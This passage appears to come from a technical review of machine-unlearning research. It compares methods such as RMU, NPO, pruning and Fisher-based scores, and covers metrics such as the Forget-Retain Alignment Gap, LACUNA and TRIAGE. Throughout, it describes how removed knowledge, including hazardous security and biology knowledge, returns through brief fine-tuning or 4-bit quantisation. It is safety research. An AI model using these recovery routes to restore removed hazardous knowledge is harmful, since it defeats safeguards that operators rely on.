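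Jia and colleagues' sparsity penalty resisted this better. Two new methods did best. One adds random noise of equal strength to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set, and the other rewards distance from the original weights. However, the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. The comparison did not include Fisher forgetting.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) found a similar trade-off in language models, using a penalty meant to make forgetting harder to reverse. A moderate penalty reduced the return of forgotten answers, but a stronger one lowered accuracy on unseen questions the model should still answer.

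### A fast return may be innocent, and a slow one may be damage

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, test whether a forgotten class can be recovered by adjusting only the final layer, without real images. A model retrained without the class can still have features that separate it from other classes, so they subtract the retrained model's recovery from the unlearned model's. Several leading unlearning methods left the class substantially recoverable, but only some of them left it more recoverable than retraining did.

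Slow relearning is also ambiguous. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) measures delay by adding up how far the error on the forget set is above its final level at each step of relearning. Differences of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 give a delay of 1.3, while 0.8, 0.1 and 0 give 0.9. SalUn, which masks weights by their forget gradient, had a long delay in the paper's tests. But after it removed a random 30% of Tiny-ImageNet, its retain accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for the retrained model, so the delay may partly reflect general damage to the model.

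Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, show that the return of forgotten material can depend on the learning rate used for unlearning. They used gradient ascent to carry out 100 deletion requests on Yi-6B, a language model. At a low learning rate, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 16.8% on the forgotten text and from 65.5% to 14.4% on the retained text. Brief further training restored these accuracies to 80.8% and 65.2%. At a learning rate ten times higher, both accuracies fell to zero and recovered only to about 2%.

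They use the term "irreversible forgetting" only for lasting losses confined to the forget set. In their tests of repeated deletion on Yi-6B, every method that permanently reduced accuracy on the forgotten text also reduced it on the retained text.

### The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, look for a way to predict relearning without running it. Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, depends on where an edit falls. A weight $W_{ij}$ connects input channel $j$ of a layer to output $i$. The researchers measure how active each channel is on the forgotten text, $x_j^f$, and on the retained text, $x_j^r$, then calculate two importance scores:

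$$C^f_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad C^r_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

A small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. The gap compares both sets of scores with the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights:

$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos\!\big(C^f,(\Delta W)^2\big)-\cos\!\big(C^r,(\Delta W)^2\big)$$

Each cosine is 1 when the changes are proportional to the scores and 0 when they do not overlap. Multiplying the whole edit by ten does not change the cosine.

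Suppose three weights of equal size have channels with activities of 4, 1 and 1 on the forgotten text and 1, 1 and 4 on the retained text. Their forget scores are 4, 1 and 0.25, and their retain scores are 0.25, 1 and 4.

| Change to the three weights | Distance moved | Alignment with forget scores | Alignment with retain scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
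| (1, 1, 1) | 1.7 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 10) | 10 | 0.06 | 0.97 | −0.91 |

Distance would rank the last edit as the most durable, although it falls entirely on a weight that mainly serves the retained text.

The form of the gradient gives a reason to expect the gap to predict relearning. An output of the layer is a sum of terms $W_{ij}x_j$, so the gradient for $W_{ij}$ contains the factor $x_j$. If a channel is almost inactive on retained text, training on that text gives its weights almost no gradient, so an edit to them stays in place. Chen and colleagues note that the argument weakens when the extra training includes forgotten text, which activates those channels again. The argument also fits plain gradient descent better than AdamW, the optimiser in their main tests. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even a weight with tiny gradients can move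 considerably.

The prediction was tested on 30 unlearned models, covering five methods, two sizes of Llama-3.2 and three forget-set sizes from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The extra training used both forgotten and retained text. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1 with the amount of material that returned.

| Models compared | Alignment gap | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
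| All 30 | −0.78 | −0.36 |
| 24, without Chen and colleagues' own method | −0.74 | −0.10 |

The second row matters because the paper's own method builds on the same scores and could have produced the correlation by itself. The evidence is still limited, because the 30 models come from only five methods and one random seed. The gap also separates concentrated edits from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones, whose scores are all close to zero.

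The distance a model moves from its original state is a weak measure of robust unlearning. Chen and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, until it had moved almost as far as their own method would move it. Its accuracy on hazardous questions about computer security fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so there was little forgetting to reverse, yet the model would have seemed robustly unlearned if judged by distance alone. The alignment gap was 0.004 for the noise and 0.092 for their method.

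Fisher scores did badly as a replacement for the activity-based scores. Across the 15 smaller models, the correlation between score and relearning was −0.92 for the activity-based scores and +0.57 for the Fisher scores, so a higher Fisher score went with more relearning. A score that multiplied curvature by the squared weight, as optimal brain damage does, gave −0.79. The Fisher result is a reason to doubt that a squared gradient alone can identify where a lasting edit should go. It does not show that edits made by Fisher forgetting or selective synaptic dampening (SSD) would reverse, because none of these models had gone through either method.

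### Forget-Retain Pruning and its cost

Chen and colleagues also use the scores to unlearn, in a method called Forget-Retain Pruning. It ranks the weights feeding each output by forget score, subtracts their retain-score rank multiplied by a penalty $\beta$, and adds a term that favours large weights. It then sets the weights with the highest totals to zero, usually 3% of those in the feed-forward layers.

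The table compares it with three other methods on the 1B model. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as bad examples. RMU pushes the model's internal response to forgotten text towards a random pattern. Selective Pruning removes whole neurons that are more active on forgotten than on retained text. Extraction strength again measures word-for-word recall of the forgotten answers. The results after further training are averages over training on retained text, on forgotten text and on both.

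| Model | Extraction: after unlearning | After further training | Utility: after unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.596 | 0.591 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.248 | 0.487 | 0.583 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.525 | 0.561 | 0.594 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.124 | 0.203 | 0.486 | 0.513 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, $\beta=0.15$ | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.494 | 0.517 |

Forget-Retain Pruning let the least forgotten material return, but the model's utility straight after pruning was 0.494, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model. Utility was slightly lower after NPO, but further training repaired nearly all of that damage and little of the damage from pruning. An operator who plans to fine-tune the model anyway would therefore lose more utility with pruning than with NPO.

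Chen and colleagues checked whether pruning resisted relearning only because it had damaged the model more. They varied the strength of RMU and of their own method, then compared models with similar utility. When these models were trained on both forgotten and retained text, extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much with RMU as with their method. This is evidence that the choice of weights contributes to the resistance, at least in comparison with RMU.

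Pruning's advantage over NPO was much smaller on the 3B model. NPO kept a utility of 0.663, slightly above the retrained model's 0.658. Its extraction strength after further training averaged 0.188. The milder of two pruned versions had a lower extraction strength, 0.151, but its utility was only 0.555. When the further training used only retained text, less material returned with NPO (0.108) than with pruning (0.127).

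Pruning does not prevent relearning indefinitely either. After ten passes through the forgotten and retained text, extraction strength on the 1B model was 0.752 with pruning, 0.820 with NPO and 0.999 with RMU. A retrained model reached only 0.365, so the pruned model still had a large advantage in relearning the forgotten text.

The researchers pruned Qwen2.5-14B without the retain penalty to remove hazardous knowledge of computer security, then trained it further on retained text only. MMLU is a broad, four-choice test of general knowledge.

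| Model | Hazardous questions: after unlearning | After further training | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective Pruning | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, $\beta=0$ | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

Forget-Retain Pruning removed the most material and none of it returned, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 12 points. That score was still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Selective Pruning removed less, but its effect also lasted, and the MMLU score fell by only 2.4 points.

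### Three explanations of why edits reverse

Siddiqui and colleagues explain resistance to relearning by how far unlearning moves the weights from the original model. In their image networks, methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. Methods that change only the outputs or internal features can succeed with a small change to the weights, which further training easily reverses.

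Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look instead at the direction of the change inside the model. They split the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B into components, a few of which account for most of the variation between texts. Unlearning mainly changed these dominant components, and further training often reversed more than 90% of that change. In their simplified theory, the share recovered along a component with variance $\sigma_k^2$ after $T$ training steps is about

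$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If $cT=3$, a component with a variance of 1 recovers 95% of its change, while one with a variance of 0.01 recovers 3%.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss. In the test, after unlearning a set of facts, the model was retrained on 80% of them and asked about the other 20%. The two groups were chosen to share as little information as possible, so relearning one should not teach the other. On hazardous computer security, MCU lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 65.0% to 64.7%. Removing the same number of middle-ranking or random components instead gave accuracies after relearning of 36.9% and 37.6%, which is good evidence that the dominant ones matter.

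Both the 37.2% and the 31.6% came from models that also used CIR, which removes dominant components from the gradients. When Xiao, Xu and colleagues added MCU to RMU without CIR, accuracy after relearning fell only from 54.6% to 53.9%, and MMLU fell from 52.8% to 49.3%.

A third explanation is that unlearning disrupts too much besides its target. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on a method called MUDMAN, gives the example of making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France. This also suppressed the capital of Italy about 75% as strongly, probably because the model was partly losing the meaning of "capital". Training on other capitals could restore that meaning, and Paris with it. MUDMAN therefore changes a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign, so that a small step serves both aims. Combined with a simulated relearning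 attack during unlearning, this beat TAR, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, by 40%. (TAR had added no resistance in Siddiqui and colleagues' image tests.)

Chen and colleagues also argue for selectivity, but the MUDMAN paper lists removing weights by importance among the approaches that did not prove robust. Another was removing neurons that were active on the forgotten task and inactive on retained ones, which is close to Selective Pruning. The paper bases these findings on small experiments and gives no detailed results, so it is hard to say why Chen and colleagues had more success.

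The quadratic approximation suggests that fine-tuning on the retain set mostly reverses the changes that harm the retained data, as in SFRon. A large change to the weights therefore lasts only if much of it lies in directions that hardly affect the loss on retained data. Adding noise in every direction meets that condition but may not remove the forgotten material. By the same reasoning, a Fisher penalty should help an edit survive training on retained data, because it steers changes towards weights with low Fisher scores on that data. None of these studies tested that prediction, and training on the forgotten data could still reverse the edit.

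### Rounding the weights can restore forgotten text

Operators often quantise a language model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning without further training. For methods that also protect the retain set, unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantising to 8 bits made little difference.

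One test used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and fan-written encyclopaedia pages about them as the retain set. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original. The two unlearned models were trained with a penalty for changing their predictions on the retain set.

| Model | Verbatim recall: full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | Retained knowledge: full precision | 4-bit |
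|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

After 4-bit quantisation, the unlearned models resembled the quantised original in both forgotten and retained knowledge. Their retained knowledge improved because quantisation also undid the damage from unlearning.

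Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rounding. With $N$ bits, the gap between neighbouring values is the largest weight in a group divided by $2^{N-1}$. If the largest weight is 0.8, the gap is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3 with 4 bits, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to different values. *QUAIL* (2026) likewise finds that changes smaller than half a gap are likely to vanish.

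Unlearning methods for language models often make such small changes because they use low learning rates and penalise damage to the retain set. Spreading an edit over many weights also makes each change smaller. An edit with a Euclidean length of 1 moves each weight by 0.001 if it is spread evenly over a million weights, but by 0.1 if it is spread over a hundred. Rounding does not erase every small change, though. If rounded values are 0.1 apart, a change of 0.01 pushes about one weight in ten across a rounding boundary, and that weight's rounded value then moves by 0.1. Over many weights, these jumps could preserve the average change, so rounding may not be the whole explanation.

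By this reasoning, a Fisher penalty that keeps all changes small would leave an edit vulnerable to being undone. Pruning should be safer, since a weight set to zero stays at zero, and so should SSD when it shrinks large weights to a tenth of their size or less.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train only the parts of the model with the largest forget gradients, at a higher learning rate, and freeze the rest. They update at most about a tenth of the model's parts. Adding this to NPO with ordinary training on the retain set cut verbatim recall after 4-bit quantisation from 66.0 to zero, but lowered retained knowledge from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent, the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

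Newer methods appear less vulnerable. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent return of knowledge after quantisation to 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit quantisation reduced utility somewhat. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantisation raised its method's knowledge score on forgotten news articles from 19.4 to 28.8, but lowered the score on forgotten books.

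Forgotten material that does not return under quantisation can still return through relearning. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image networks, lowering the precision did not bring back the forgotten images before the networks collapsed at about 8 bits, but training on the retain set restored nearly all of those images.

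## Measurements of which weights were changed

Methods that score weights before changing them assume that the scores find the weights that hold the unwanted material, so changing only those weights will spare the rest of the model. This assumption can fail because the scores pick the wrong weights or because the choice of weights matters little. Accuracy after unlearning cannot distinguish between these two failures, because it does not show where the material was stored.

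Comparing the weights that two scores select does not show where training stored the data either. SalUn's mask and the ratio used by selective synaptic dampening (SSD) both come from gradients on the forget set, so they could select many of the same weights even if gradients were a poor guide to the data's location. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call this kind of check circular because it measures only whether two methods agree. One way to avoid the problem is to choose the weights first and then train the data into those weights alone.

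### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, planted knowledge in this way in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, using TOFU's invented authors. They worked with value vectors, the rows of the second weight matrix in each feed-forward layer. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how strongly the text activates it. Earlier research suggests that they store much of a model's factual knowledge. The experiment had three steps:

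1. Fine-tune the model on 90% of the authors, updating all the weights. The result serves as the retrained model.
2. Choose a random 10% of the value vectors and train the model on the other authors, updating only those vectors.
3. Unlearn these authors by updating either the same vectors or an equal number chosen at random from the rest.

To compare the two choices fairly, Lee and colleagues blended the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions and plotted forgetting against retention. The table gives the area under this curve, averaged over five seeds; higher is better. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

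| Unlearning method | Llama: other vectors | Llama: true vectors | OLMo: other vectors | OLMo: true vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Knowing the true vectors made no measurable difference. A second measure, forget quality at the point where utility has dropped to 95% of its starting value, gave the same result. Across both measures, the true vectors did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, and every p-value was above 0.3. A comparison with five seeds could miss a small benefit, but the average difference in area was at most 0.018.

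The unlearning losses act only on the model's outputs or on one layer's activity, so they might fail to benefit from updating the right vectors. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained Llama's feed-forward layers to reproduce the retrained model's outputs at every layer. Updating the wrong vectors worked about as well as updating the right ones.

They also tested three existing ways of choosing vectors, without planting anything. One picks the vectors that the forgotten text activates most. MemFlex looks for large forget gradients that point in a different direction from the retain gradients. WAGLE multiplies each weight by its forget gradient and corrects for the retain set, using the average curvature on that set. With NPO and 10% of the vectors, choosing at random beat all three methods on both measures and in both models, although some of the differences in area were tiny.

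The original version of WAGLE selects individual weights, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test that way, updating the 80% of weights that WAGLE ranked highest. Updating a random 80% again did slightly better, with an area of 0.536 against 0.532. This comparison is less informative because a random 80% would include about 80% of the weights WAGLE selects.

### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

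Boglioni and colleagues planted knowledge at a finer scale, in individual weights, and measured whether unlearning methods changed those weights. They used two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and synthetic profiles of 1,200 people. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group a separate random 5% of the eligible weights. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks.

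Training then continued on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data. Ordinary text could update every weight, but each person's details could update only the weights of that person's group. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorised enough of the details to be useful. The people to forget came from three groups and the people to retain from another three, so the planted weights for the forget set made up 15% of the eligible weights. For each type of detail (email address, phone number, birth city and driving licence number), the final test used 100 people to forget and 100 to retain, all of whose details the model had memorised.

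The precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight ranks above one chosen at random from the other weights, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Boglioni and colleagues ranked the weights in several ways, including by how far unlearning moved them and whether it reversed the change made during planting. They reported each method's highest score across these rankings.

The experiments covered three existing methods. AlphaEdit rewrites facts in selected feed-forward layers and is designed to leave other facts unchanged. MemFlex updates only the modules it selects, while SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO, can update the whole model. For comparison, OracleGrad is given the true mask and applies gradient difference only to the planted weights.

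The table shows the results for forgetting email addresses. The middle columns give the percentage of words or word fragments in the correct answers that the model still predicted.

| Model | Method | Precision | Forgotten answers | Retained answers | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
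| 1B | SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

None of the existing methods found the planted weights. Across all four types of detail and both models, AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.500 or 0.501, and SimNPO scored 0.512 to 0.516. OracleGrad had high precision because its design prevented it from changing anything outside the mask.

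A method could forget well without being precise. On the 7B model, MemFlex suppressed the email addresses as completely as OracleGrad did. MemFlex still ranked each correct word of the retained answers first, but it gave those answers an average probability of 0.0%, compared with 99.9% for OracleGrad. SimNPO preserved the retained answers but lost 25 to 31 points on MMLU when unlearning the 7B model, whereas OracleGrad lost at most 1.5 points.

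Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the forgotten details would return by fine-tuning the unlearned models on other people's details and then making 200 attempts to extract the forgotten ones. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after OracleGrad. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted extraction equally well. The 7B model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, an exception the researchers could not explain.

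### Why a gradient can miss the planted weights

A small invented example shows how unlearning can correct an answer without finding where the underlying fact is stored. Suppose a layer multiplies ten inputs by ten weights and adds the results. Training can change only the first weight, and stores a fact by raising it by 1. The text to be forgotten sets all ten inputs to 1.

The gradient is now the same for all ten weights because it depends on the inputs and the output error, not on which weight was free to learn. Gradient descent therefore lowers every weight by 0.1. This corrects the output, but 90% of the change is to weights that never stored the fact.

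The mistake makes the output 0.9 too low on a retained text that activates only the other nine inputs. Further training on that text raises the nine weights by 0.1 each, and the forgotten fact returns at 90% of its original strength. Changing only the first weight would have caused no damage to repair. Including this retained text in the unlearning loss would also have prevented the problem, but a retain set rarely covers everything a language model can do.

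A Fisher score averages the squares of the same gradients, so it would also be equal for all ten weights. This is a reason to expect Fisher-based selection to do badly on planted weights, but Boglioni and colleagues did not test it, and their comparison did not include SSD or any pruning method.

### How far the planted tests apply

Ordinary training can change every weight, and it changes weights with large gradients the most, rather than assigning facts to random, separate weights. A gradient-based score might therefore locate knowledge learned in ordinary training more easily than it locates the weights in LACUNA. But related facts probably share weights, so perhaps no set of weights holds only the unwanted material. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localised.

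The random masks also put methods that select whole layers or modules at a disadvantage. Every eligible matrix contains about the same share of planted weights, so choosing one matrix over another cannot raise the precision score. AlphaEdit and MemFlex had no better precision when measured only within the components they can edit.

The results of the two planted tests seem to conflict on whether targeting the right location helps, but the tests stored the retained knowledge differently. Lee and colleagues trained the retained authors into all the weights, so the true vectors also held retained knowledge. In LACUNA, the retained people's details were stored in separate weights that OracleGrad could not change, so a precise edit was bound to do less harm.

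LACUNA also has no run in which OracleGrad uses a random mask of the same size, the control that Lee and colleagues relied on. OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in both their loss and the weights they can change, so either difference could explain OracleGrad's better results. The evidence is strong that existing methods miss the planted weights, but weaker that changing those weights causes better and more lasting forgetting.

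### Choosing components by what they do

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for where two language models store knowledge learned in ordinary training, and identified weight vectors for hundreds of concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Destroying the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks that try to recover it. This evidence for the location comes from an intervention, so it avoids the circular check.

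In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) chose which components to edit by their function. They distinguished the feed-forward layers that look up a fact about a person from the later components that turn the fact into an answer. Methods that trace which components affect the output tend to find the later ones. Editing these later components can block one way of expressing a fact while leaving the model able to express it in other ways.

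One of their tests used facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the model's internal activity after each layer, then selected the layers over which the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. They trained only those layers so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, while preserving other facts and ordinary text. They compared this with training components found by output tracing, random components, all feed-forward layers, or the whole model. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of weights.

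The results are averages over Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. When Guo and colleagues changed the question to multiple choice, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after editing the lookup layers and up to 63% after editing components found by output tracing. On a second set of facts, editing the lookup layers also changed the answers to similar but unrelated questions slightly less often.

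The choice of components mattered much less when the edit covered every athlete in a sport. Most of these experiments also replaced an answer instead of removing it, which is an easier result to define. They still show a benefit that the planted test by Lee and colleagues was not designed to detect, since that test measured neither multiple-choice answers nor relearning.

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, 2025) also reports a benefit from localisation. Its method, DEL, selects weights that are critical for the forgotten examples and fine-tunes only those on the retain set. DEL gave better trade-offs between unlearning and accuracy than earlier ways of choosing weights. This is evidence that some selections work better than others, but not that the model stored the examples in the selected weights.

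### Fisher scores as a measuring instrument

TRIAGE, the evaluation by Ataee and Triantafillou, uses the diagonal empirical Fisher to compare a model before and after unlearning. For a collection of text $C$, let $\hat F(C;w)$ be the list of scores for all the measured weights. If unlearning changes the weights from $w$ to $w'$, the relative shift is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat F(C;w)-\hat F(C;w')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;w)\rVert}\times 100\%$$

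The formula measures how much the model's sensitivity to its weights has changed, not how far the weights moved. A weight that unlearning did not change can get a new score because other weights changed. The largest scores also dominate the result. If three weights have scores of 10, 1 and 1 before unlearning and 10, 0 and 0 afterwards, two of them have lost all their importance, but the shift is only 14%.

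Ataee and Triantafillou compute the shift on three collections: the text to forget, adjacent text from the same field that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. They assign each unlearned model to the first of these classes that fits:

- **No-op:** all three shifts are below 1.5%.
- **Globally destructive:** the shift on general text is above 1% and at least 75% of the larger of the other two.
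- **Partially localised:** the shift is smaller on adjacent text than on forgotten text.
- **Collateral dominant:** the shift on adjacent text is at least as large as on forgotten text.

They tested 12 methods on up to four models. The table shows eight of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, where the target was hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Adaptive RMU adjusts how strongly RMU pushes on the model's internal activity. The last two columns give the fall in accuracy as a percentage of its original value.

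| Method | Class | Shift: forgotten text | Adjacent text | General text | Accuracy lost: forgotten | Adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | partially localised | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | collateral dominant | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | collateral dominant | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| SimNPO | collateral dominant | 6.56% | 11.62% | 2.20% | 32.0% | 22.9% |
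| DPO | collateral dominant | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| LoKU with FILA | globally destructive | 14.21% | 14.41% | 12.20% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Gradient ascent | globally destructive | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |
| Gradient difference | globally destructive | 2.81% | 4.69% | 11.40% | 55.1% | 59.0% |

Of the other four methods, three changed almost nothing and one damaged the model globally. Results on the adjacent text show that RMU and DPO also affected related knowledge. Comparing only forgotten and general text would have made both look highly selective.

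RMU was the only method whose shift was larger on the forgotten text than on the adjacent text, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The gap was one percentage point, smaller than the margin of error for the adjacent text (6.04% ± 1.19 points, 95% confidence interval). It came entirely from computer security, where the shift was 8.12% on the forgotten text and 6.06% on the adjacent text. In biology the shifts were 5.98% and 6.03%, so RMU affected the text it should have preserved as much as the text it should have removed.

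Ataee and Triantafillou ran LoKU with FILA, which uses Fisher scores to initialise the adapter, on three models. It affected general text almost as much as the hazardous text, and was globally destructive on all three models. On a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, they ran LoKU without FILA, and the result was collateral dominant. No model received both versions, so these results do not show that the Fisher scores caused the wider damage.

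The internal measurements did not predict the damage to answers. Across the 12 methods, the gap between the shifts on forgotten and adjacent text had a correlation of −0.13 with the corresponding gap in accuracy. DPO produced the largest shift on adjacent text but little loss of accuracy there. Ataee and Triantafillou do not claim to know whether that shift was harmless or did damage that the questions did not detect, and they point out that nobody has a ground truth for where the knowledge was.

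A large shift on forgotten text does not mean lasting removal either. After brief training on 50 of the forgotten documents, the RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions and the Adaptive RMU model regained 30. The gradient ascent and LoKU models regained almost nothing, but only because they had already collapsed.

The classes also depend on the model and the target. RMU was partially localised on two Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B. When the target was text from the Harry Potter books, NPO on Llama-3.1-8B produced a shift of 13.29% on the forgotten text and 0.03% on the adjacent text. This separation is much cleaner than with hazardous knowledge, but the task may also have been easier. By one of Ataee and Triantafillou's counts, the forgotten and adjacent book texts shared fewer of their most important weights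 before unlearning than the adjacent text shared with Wikipedia.

The 12 methods tested with TRIAGE did not include SSD, SalUn or pruning methods such as Forget-Retain Pruning, Selective Pruning and MANU. Eleven of the 12 trained low-rank adapters on the same parts of the model, which may change it differently from updating individual weights. Applying TRIAGE to pruned models would also need care, because a weight set to zero can still have a large gradient and therefore a high Fisher score.

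### The path to the retrained model

Another way to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one is to test the models that lie between them. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, move in small steps along the straight line between the two sets of weights:

$$w(t)=(1-t)\,w_{\text{retrained}}+t\,w_{\text{unlearned}},\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

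Two models probably rely on similar internal mechanisms if performance stays steady along the line between their weights, and on different ones if it gets worse in the middle. Golatkar and colleagues found that the retain loss was nearly flat between an original and a retrained image network, but did not measure forgetting along the line.

On TOFU, Cheng and Amiri found that most of the approximate methods they tested were not smoothly connected to the retrained model on measures of forgetting, even when the two models had similar utility. Only NPO resembled retraining. The language-model tests covered gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, so they are not direct evidence about Fisher noise, SSD or pruning. The measure of forgetting on TOFU is a p-value, which can change abruptly when the model's answers change only slightly.

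Models on a path connecting two sets of weights can give similar answers but differ greatly in what an attacker could learn from them. Cheng and Amiri used a curved path to join two models that RMU had unlearned with different random seeds. Scores for forgotten and retained news articles hardly changed along the path, but a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100, where 0 is ideal.

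How far the weights have moved is an equally poor measure of how much a model has forgotten. Along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones, the model often behaved much like the original for most of the way, and strong forgetting appeared only near certain points. Word-for-word recall fell before knowledge of the content did, so an edit that stops early may leave a model unable to recite a text but still able to answer questions about it.
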